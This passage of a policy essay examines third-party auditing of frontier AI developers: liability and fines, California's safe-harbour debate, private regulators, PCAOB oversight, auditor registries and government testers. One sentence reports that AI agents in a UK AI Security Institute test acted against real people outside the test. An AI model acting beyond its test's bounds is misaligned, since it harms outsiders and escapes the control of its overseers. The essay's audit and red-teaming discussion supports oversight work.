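| Replacement of public inspection | European certification of breast implants | All of the above, without a regulator to catch mistakes | Nobody else is looking |

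Even the weaker effects change how companies behave towards auditors. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is sensible advice for a client, but a company that follows it might send its worst news through its lawyers, where the auditor can't read it. A law that requires audits should therefore also specify what the auditor is entitled to see.

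If models must pass an audit before release, most of the models blocked could be safe. Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and an auditor catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the auditor would fail 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones on average, so about 84% of the blocked models would be safe. The requirement could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release would be a disaster and a delay costs a few weeks' revenue. But the number of safe models blocked is a good reason to follow a failed audit with a deeper one instead of a permanent ban.

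Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position two years earlier that it wasn't obvious what standards would be appropriate.

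Other proposals would give the audit less force. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a draft federal bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment, while OpenAI's plan would give the government only an advisory role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means that cutting CAISI's staff would weaken the rule without a change in the law.

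### When a threat deters

Suppose a company can make an extra $20 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model ten days early. Call the gain *G*, the chance of getting caught *p*, and the loss if caught *L*. A company that cares only about money will run the tests only if *pL* is greater than *G*.

Even if auditors caught every shortcut (*p* = 1), the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would make *pL* only a twentieth of the gain. Better audits therefore can't make up for the low penalty. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and $3 million, the maximum for a later violation, about every half hour.

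The fine could be larger if a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation. Eight violations could bring fines of up to $22 million, which would slightly exceed the gain if the company were certain to be caught. A company might also obey the law because its managers think they should, or because they don't want the Attorney General to sue them. But the fines alone probably won't deter a very large developer determined to take a profitable shortcut.

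Other losses could make up the difference. Although only the state can sue under the Illinois law, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of it, leaves people's rights under other laws intact. Someone whom a model injures could therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The company could also lose customers who read the audit report. With some invented but plausible figures, the expected losses look like this:

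| Expected loss from the shortcut | Auditor reports 20% of shortcuts | Auditor reports 90% of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| $20 million of profit from customers who leave if they learn of it | $4 million | $18 million |
| Damages, from a 0.1% higher chance of a $10 billion disaster and a 50% chance of having to pay | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $9.2 million | $23.9 million |

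Only the total for the better auditor exceeds the $20 million gain. In this example the auditor deters the company mainly by informing its customers, and the fine hardly matters. A company whose customers don't care about safety would still take the shortcut.

The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst risks, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a disaster that costs $10 trillion. Victims may also struggle to prove that the model caused the harm or that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took care, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities.

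### Insurers and government buyers

Insurance can weaken or strengthen this threat. If an insurer covers the damages and charges every developer the same premium, developers no longer have a financial reason to avoid the risk. If the insurer instead uses audits to set premiums, a careless developer pays more long before a court could order it to pay anything.

There is a precedent in electrical safety, where American fire insurers helped fund the testing laboratory now known as UL in the 1890s because faulty wiring was costing them money. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises an event at which a speaker for Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, made this comparison and listed eligibility for insurance among the reasons for a company to seek verification. Insurers learned about fires from thousands of claims, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes,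 so they may not know how much of a discount a good audit deserves.

Governments can also refuse to buy from companies without a good audit. This is easier to arrange than a new regulator, and it may persuade companies that want the prestige of public contracts to get audited. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content. But California agencies have access to Anthropic's Claude, and an agency that has built its work around a model will find it hard to drop the supplier, so the threat is more believable before the first contract than at renewal. The threat also has little effect on a developer that earns only 1% of its revenue from governments.

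### The safe harbour that California dropped

Safe harbours instead offer legal protection to companies that accept an audit. The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let licensed private bodies certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, the defendant could have escaped liability by showing that the product was certified when the harm occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

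The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this near-total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarizes each version of the bill, includes the presumption in drafts from 2025 but not in later ones. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that the bill had stalled and that its sponsor, Fathom, planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection.

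The law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 contains no safe harbour. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Using an auditor is voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

Suppose a developer ignores a month of complaints that its certified medical chatbot recommends the wrong doses, and a patient dies. Under the March 2025 draft, the developer could win by producing the certificate. Under the amended draft, the court would presume that the developer had taken care, but the family could use the complaints to show otherwise. This presumption would have been weaker than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. Under the enacted law, the court can weigh the audit along with the complaints.

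Read literally, the enacted clause makes the existence of the audit relevant but doesn't mention its result. Courts will presumably want to know the result too. The family's lawyers could then quote any warnings the auditor gave, so an audit could hurt the developer as much as help it.

Supporters of a safe harbour think a voluntary scheme has to offer companies something in return for being audited. Fathom describes the reward as a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A developer that does everything experts recommend may still lose a lawsuit because a jury decides in hindsight that it should have done more. If a licensed verifier could decide in advance what counts as careful, more developers might accept an audit. A group of academics and civil society experts also told the Senate committee that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency could.

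The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, replied that a company can already defend itself in court by showing that it followed good standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights if the standards are bad. The enacted clause is close to this position.

The committee worried that certified companies would stop looking for new risks. A company that deployed a certified product might even avoid investigating its dangers, so that nobody could show it had caused harm intentionally. Verifiers might also lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom hoped to become a verifier, though it says it takes no donations from corporations. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because it found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, so companies did not all support the offer.

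Much of this dispute depends on how good the auditors are. Suppose certification protects the company in the table above from damages, unless the auditor catches the shortcut and the company loses its certificate. With the better auditor, expected damages fall only from $5 million to $4.5 million, and the total of $23.4 million still deters the company. With the weaker one, expected damages fall from $5 million to $1 million, and the total drops from $9.2 million to $5.2 million. A safe harbour therefore does little harm if auditors are excellent, but removes much of the remaining deterrence if they are poor. Since nobody has yet measured how often AI auditors miss serious breaches, California was probably right to wait.

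A pending Ohio bill, HB 628, would create a presumption against liability for injuries from verified AI systems, according to an analysis from the Ohio Legislature.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), would have shielded AI developers from some liability without requiring an audit. A developer wouldn't have been liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 people, or did $1 billion of damage, as long as it hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on the model. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". His criticism seems fair, because the developer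 would largely write the conditions for its own immunity. Both companies later supported the Illinois law that requires audits.

### Licensed private regulators

Some people want auditors to do much of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. Each private regulator would choose its own rules and tests, and companies would choose among the regulators. The government would inspect the regulators and take away the licences of any whose clients did badly.

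Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that private regulators could pay higher salaries, invent better tests and compete to make compliance cheap. Their idea has influenced current policy. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop on independent verification organisations (IVOs) where Hadfield gave the keynote.

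The scheme depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, it can count crashes per million miles, so a lenient regulator's poor results will soon show. For AI catastrophes, it would have almost nothing to count. Suppose the government wants each developer to have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, but a lenient regulator lets each of its five clients run a 1-in-100 risk. After ten years, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of them had caused a catastrophe (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). In that case, the lenient regulator would look as good as a strict one, and it would probably be cheaper and have more clients.

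The government could instead judge private regulators by the quality of their tests, or repeat some of their work, but it would then need many of the experts that the scheme was meant to save it from hiring.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, offers a way to combine private checks with public power. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators begin at the bottom with advice and persuasion, which are cheap and work on most companies. If a company doesn't cooperate, they move up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. Companies respond to persuasion partly because they know these penalties can follow.

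They also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, the company's compliance staff monitor them, and the state punishes violations. Recent American laws on safety frameworks closely resemble this. The main difference is that Illinois doesn't have to approve a framework before the company starts using it. Illinois also lacks the most severe sanctions in their pyramid, because it can fine a developer under the Act but can't suspend a model. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, and the federal FRONTIER Act bill would allow emergency suspensions.

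One objection to both approaches is capture, where regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. Cooperation makes this more likely, as Ayres and Braithwaite accept. They propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue when the regulator won't. American AI laws do little of this, since companies can redact their reports and only the Attorney General can sue for violations. A private regulator has another reason to please companies, because they are its customers. But public regulators can be captured too, and an administration that favours an industry can weaken them quickly.

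### What happened at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf. This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, then made the software more powerful late in development. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

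In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's weak oversight of the people doing its delegated work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did this work had perceived potential "undue pressure". Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the change to MCAS.

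This is stronger evidence against letting a company's own staff certify its products than against using outside auditors. Flying also became much safer during decades of delegation, so delegation doesn't always fail. But two of the problems could easily recur with AI: the product changed after officials had formed a view of it, and the regulator no longer knew enough about the details to notice.

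The crashes also show the limits of deterrence. They cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than fixing MCAS in time would have cost. Even a huge loss (*L*) doesn't deter managers who believe its probability (*p*) is close to zero.

The case for delegation is also weaker for frontier AI than for aviation in one respect. The FAA would need an enormous staff to check every part of every aircraft, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. The Institute suggests that having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. The government would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, so it may need private auditors anyway. It could use them to gather evidence while keeping the power to repeat their tests and stop a release.

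### When the auditor is liable

In Europe, private certifiers rather than government agencies approve many medical devices before sale. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. French inspectors discovered in 2010 that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Because PIP had gone bankrupt, many of the hundreds of thousands of women who had received its implants sought compensation from TÜV.

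TÜV made eight visits to PIP in about ten years and announced all of them in advance. A German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A German court then rejected the patient's claim. In France, after years of conflicting judgments, a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

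An AI auditor could also miss a fraud and owe the victims nothing if the law requires it only to read the documents a company provides. The EU has since required certifiers of higher-risk devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Legislators who want AI auditors to search for deception should likewise write that duty into the law, and do so before the first scandal.

Liability would also give auditors a reason to be strict. In the earlier example, an audit firm could expect to gain $500,000 by being lenient, because there was only a 5% chance of a scandal costing it $5 million. If the firm also had to pay $12 million in damages after a scandal, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $850,000, more than the $750,000 expected cost of a harsh report.

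But too much liability could leave nobody willing to do audits. A non-profit with 50 staff can't pay for even a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make financial auditors liable for ordinary negligence to everyone who might rely on their reports, because the possible claims had no clear limit. The court left them liable for fraud.

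The federal proposals tend to protect auditors from lawsuits. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a June 2026 draft combined twice-yearly audits with a liability shield for IVOs. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, but allow a narrow right to sue them in federal court.

Some protection from liability is reasonable for auditors, but broad immunity would remove one of the few financial penalties for a careless audit. It would be better to cap damages for ordinary mistakes but not for dishonesty or gross negligence, roughly as Germany already does for financial auditors. Auditors could then insure themselves against the capped amount, but one that knowingly approved a false claim could still be bankrupted.

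## Who licenses and oversees the auditors

Nobody needs a licence to audit a frontier developer, and the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. A careless auditor can be punished through a lawsuit after a disaster, but the threat of a lawsuit can't prevent incompetent auditors from taking the job.

An audit requirement can't work well without enough skilled auditors, rules for their work, and a body that licenses auditors and removes bad ones. Auditors also need legal protection for tests done in good faith, and officials need to understand the reports they receive. So far, there are some capable auditors, but most of the rest is missing or exists only on paper.

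### Who could audit a frontier developer now

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column that the Chicago Tribune also ran, objected that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Four trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had already called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups were opposing a bill to register auditors, and they represent technology companies that might have to pay for audits. But their request for certified professionals who answer to someone for misconduct was reasonable.

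The complaint is about half right. People with most of the necessary skills exist, but they work in different organisations.

| Who | Examples | What they can already do | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | KPMG, EY, Deloitte | Sample records, test internal controls, sign opinions for others to rely on | People who can jailbreak a model or judge a biology test |
| Security assessors | Schellman | Check who can reach sensitive systems, and certify procedures | Experience with dangerous model capabilities |
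| Specialist research groups | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Test models, attack safeguards, criticise risk reports | Staff, and practice in giving formal opinions |
| Government testers | UK AI Security Institute | Test models with help from national security experts | In most countries, a legal right of access |

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. This seems correct, despite Desai's commercial interest. Desai also complains that the White House accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

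These groups could work together. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks some of the skills. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, already sell a joint product that pairs an examination of a company's data controls with technical tests of its AI agents. The Illinois law also lets an auditor contract with safety experts instead of employing them. But the lead auditor has to sign the report, so an accountant might certify a judgement about virology that only a subcontractor understood. It would help if each specialist signed a separate conclusion.

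The number of people needed is probably small. METR's autumn review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, mostly to answer one question. Answering seven such questions at each of six developers would take about 1,150 staff-weeks (2.5 × 11 × 7 × 6), or roughly 25 people working all year. This crude estimate suggests a shortage of a few dozen people with rare skills. The shortage would be worse if all six developers wanted their audits in the same 11 weeks, which would take about 105 people.

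Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, auditing six developers would cost $1.8–3.6 million at AAL-1 and at least $6 million at AAL-2. The developers can easily afford this, but $6 million is a small market for several audit firms to share. A large accounting firm might not train a team for it unless the team could also sell advice to AI companies, which would create conflicts of interest.

Auditors also lack computing power. Tests that retrain a frontier model will usually have to run on the developer's own chips, because the weights stay with the developer. A developer could slow an audit by saying its chips were busy. Illinois gives auditors no express right to test a model or to use the computers they would need.

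### Protection for honest testing

An auditor who tries to get a model to plan a cyberattack is doing much the same thing as a criminal who tries it. A contract with the developer normally gives the auditor permission. Researchers without one may lose their accounts for breaking the terms of use, or face a claim under anti-hacking laws. The developer's permission isn't enough for some tests. For example, making or possessing sexual images of children is generally a crime, even if the purpose is to test whether a filter blocks them.

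Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to protect good-faith research and auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. This would protect the tester, unlike the safe harbours that shield developers from lawsuits. They add that the protection shouldn't leave a gap in liability. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026, for example, AI agents acted against real people outside the test. A law that excused anything done in good faith could leave such people without compensation.

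A sensible rule might protect auditors from claims by the developer, and from prosecution for approved tests, but let injured outsiders sue. "Best practices" would still be hard to define in a field with few agreed practices.

### California's registry

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, neither of which contains this kind of protection. One creates a registry of auditors, and the other lets the state recognise some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

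From 1 January 2029, California's registry law will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires, but probably not research such as METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. If "state law" means California law, an audit done only to check compliance with Illinois law wouldn't require registration either.

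Registered auditors must follow several rules:

- They can't audit systems or controls that they materially designed or ran.
- Individual auditors can't seek a job with the company during the audit, or work on an audit of matters they were responsible for there in the previous 12 months.
- The team must collectively have the skills the audit needs.
- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any gaps in access or evidence.
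- The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version doesn't.

Registration is much weaker than a licence. An applicant has to provide contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, any certifications it holds, and its procedures, including the standards it uses. The law doesn't require applicants to pass an exam, or the agency to check their competence before issuing a registration number. The agency can add professional standards later.

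Once auditors are registered, the agency may investigate when someone reports a violation. It can refer the case to the Attorney General, or remove the auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. But the law doesn't require the agency to inspect any audits. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, but received hardly any. The problem could be worse in California because the auditor has to give its report only to the audited company, which is unlikely to complain that the auditor was too lenient. Complaints are more likely to come from the auditor's staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

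Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's existing standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate rules, but it may leave accounting experts to decide whether an auditor tested an AI model properly.

The registry also has to cover at least part of its own cost. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year. If fees covered all of that, 20 registered auditors would each pay $250,000–$500,000 a year, about the price of an AAL-1 audit, while 1,000 would each pay $5,000–$10,000. Many auditors could register, since the law covers many kinds of AI audit, but the state may still need to subsidise the registry so that fees don't drive out small non-profits.

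### IVOs in California and Virginia

California's other law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary status for auditors. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising an auditor as an IVO. The agency must consider whether the auditor can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Applicants propose their own tests and methods.

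The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status. The grounds it must consider include misleading statements in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Every IVO must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

A July 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for obeying the law and advanced standards for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in every industry from health care to transport. The enacted law instead requires the agency to identify existing standards with the help of working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise, but the agency can't identify a good standard for testing biological risks if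 nobody has written one.

SB 813 sets no date by which the agency must recognise the first IVO. Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's ban on unregistered audits takes effect. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably go to firms that no state has vetted for this work.

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist and what the framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also evaluate whether the state could license IVOs and whether Virginia's information technology agency could administer the framework. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026.

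The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits and advised legislators on some of these bills, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. That may be optimistic, because the law lets the commission recommend against one. The state also budgeted only $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the cost of the cheapest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

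### How accountants are overseen

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron collapsed. Accounting firms must register with it before they can audit companies listed in the United States. The board can fine auditors, ban individuals from the work and cancel a firm's registration.

California's agency waits for complaints, but the board inspects firms on a schedule. It inspects those with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, explains the process in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of their report, and then the board publishes the results. The board issues more than 150 reports a year.

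The most serious finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been correct. An AI auditor who never opened the test logs would deserve the same finding, even if the developer had run every test.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

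| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found a deficiency rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025. These figures probably exaggerate how bad the average audit is, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. Still, accountants often sign without enough evidence, even though they have had detailed rules and professional exams for generations. The first AI auditors will have neither, so they will probably not do better.

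### Whether the accounting board is still strict

The Big Four's sharp improvement in 2025 may be misleading. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its fall from 28% to 5%. Kramer is sceptical and calculates that random variation would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14–17% instead of 8%.

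Kramer suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) above it, may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. The four firms' reports all had the same date the year before, but this time the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The board's chair used to work at EY. The evidence is weak, as Kramer more or less admits, and inspectors could also have chosen easier audits. But the drafts are confidential by law, so the public can't find out which explanation is right.

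There are other reasons to worry about the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

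The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) still has considerable resources. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved a $350m budget for 2027 and a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. In November it set up five enforcement units, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026). One is called "super intelligence", but the board oversees the auditors of listed companies and brokerage firms and has no general authority over AI safety audits.

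### An equivalent for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want accreditation to have several tiers and specialties, so that a firm could qualify to check a developer's security but not its biological safeguards. This seems better than a single licence, because few organisations have all the skills.

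The strongest evidence for a body that oversees auditors is the Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported more honestly under a system that included repeating some of their measurements. Published inspection results also help customers choose. For example, a company looking for an accountant in 2024 could have learned that inspectors found serious faults in 86% of the BDO audits they had checked the year before.

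However, an AI board would have far fewer audits to learn from. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, while an AI auditor might do three audits in total. An auditor that makes a serious mistake in one audit in five would have about a 51% chance of completing three without one (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The board couldn't rank auditors by their fault rates, so it would have to examine each audit closely and rerun some of the tests. To do this, it would have to hire skilled staff from the same few dozen people that the auditors and developers want.

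A body that inspects AI auditors would also need written standards to inspect against. PCAOB inspectors can check whether an auditor followed a written auditing standard. For now, an inspector who thought an AI auditor had tried too few jailbreaks would have only a professional opinion to rely on.

The PCAOB's recent history is the most worrying part of the comparison, because it is already a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and that design didn't protect it from an administration that wanted weaker oversight. Congress can't easily solve this by making board members hard to fire, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that the SEC must be able to remove them at will. An AI board could at least publish its inspectors' original findings along with any changes its leaders made. If the PCAOB did this, people could check Kramer's suspicion.

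An AI board would still be worth having. There are so few audits that it could start with a small staff and check all of them, and it would be much easier to set up before audit firms become large enough to lobby against it.

### Government testers

Governments could also do some of the testing themselves. A public tester has no client to lose, can use secret intelligence about threats, and doesn't need to make a profit. The UK AI Security Institute clearly has the technical skill, but it depends on developers for access to models before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal to give this access in September raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a private group that had investigated OpenAI.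 Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but letting companies choose their examiners also lets them avoid ones they dislike.

The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law. The US testing centre has more influence over American developers than the British institute does, but its independence is in doubt. The centre, now known as CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House also negotiates with AI companies, and it could want a favoured company's model to pass or a critic's model to fail, though the report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

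That matters more if the same centre also licenses the private auditors. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have let the centre set IVOs' qualifications, review their findings, and suspend or revoke their licences, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One office could then influence both the government's tests and the private audits meant to provide a second opinion. Giving licensing to a separate body would be safer, with the government testers repeating a sample of the auditors' work to reveal any disagreements.

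A government that leaves testing to private auditors still needs a few experts of its own. In Illinois, someone in the offices that receive audit reports should be able to recognise a poor test of a model's biological weapons risk, even if no one there can jailbreak a model.
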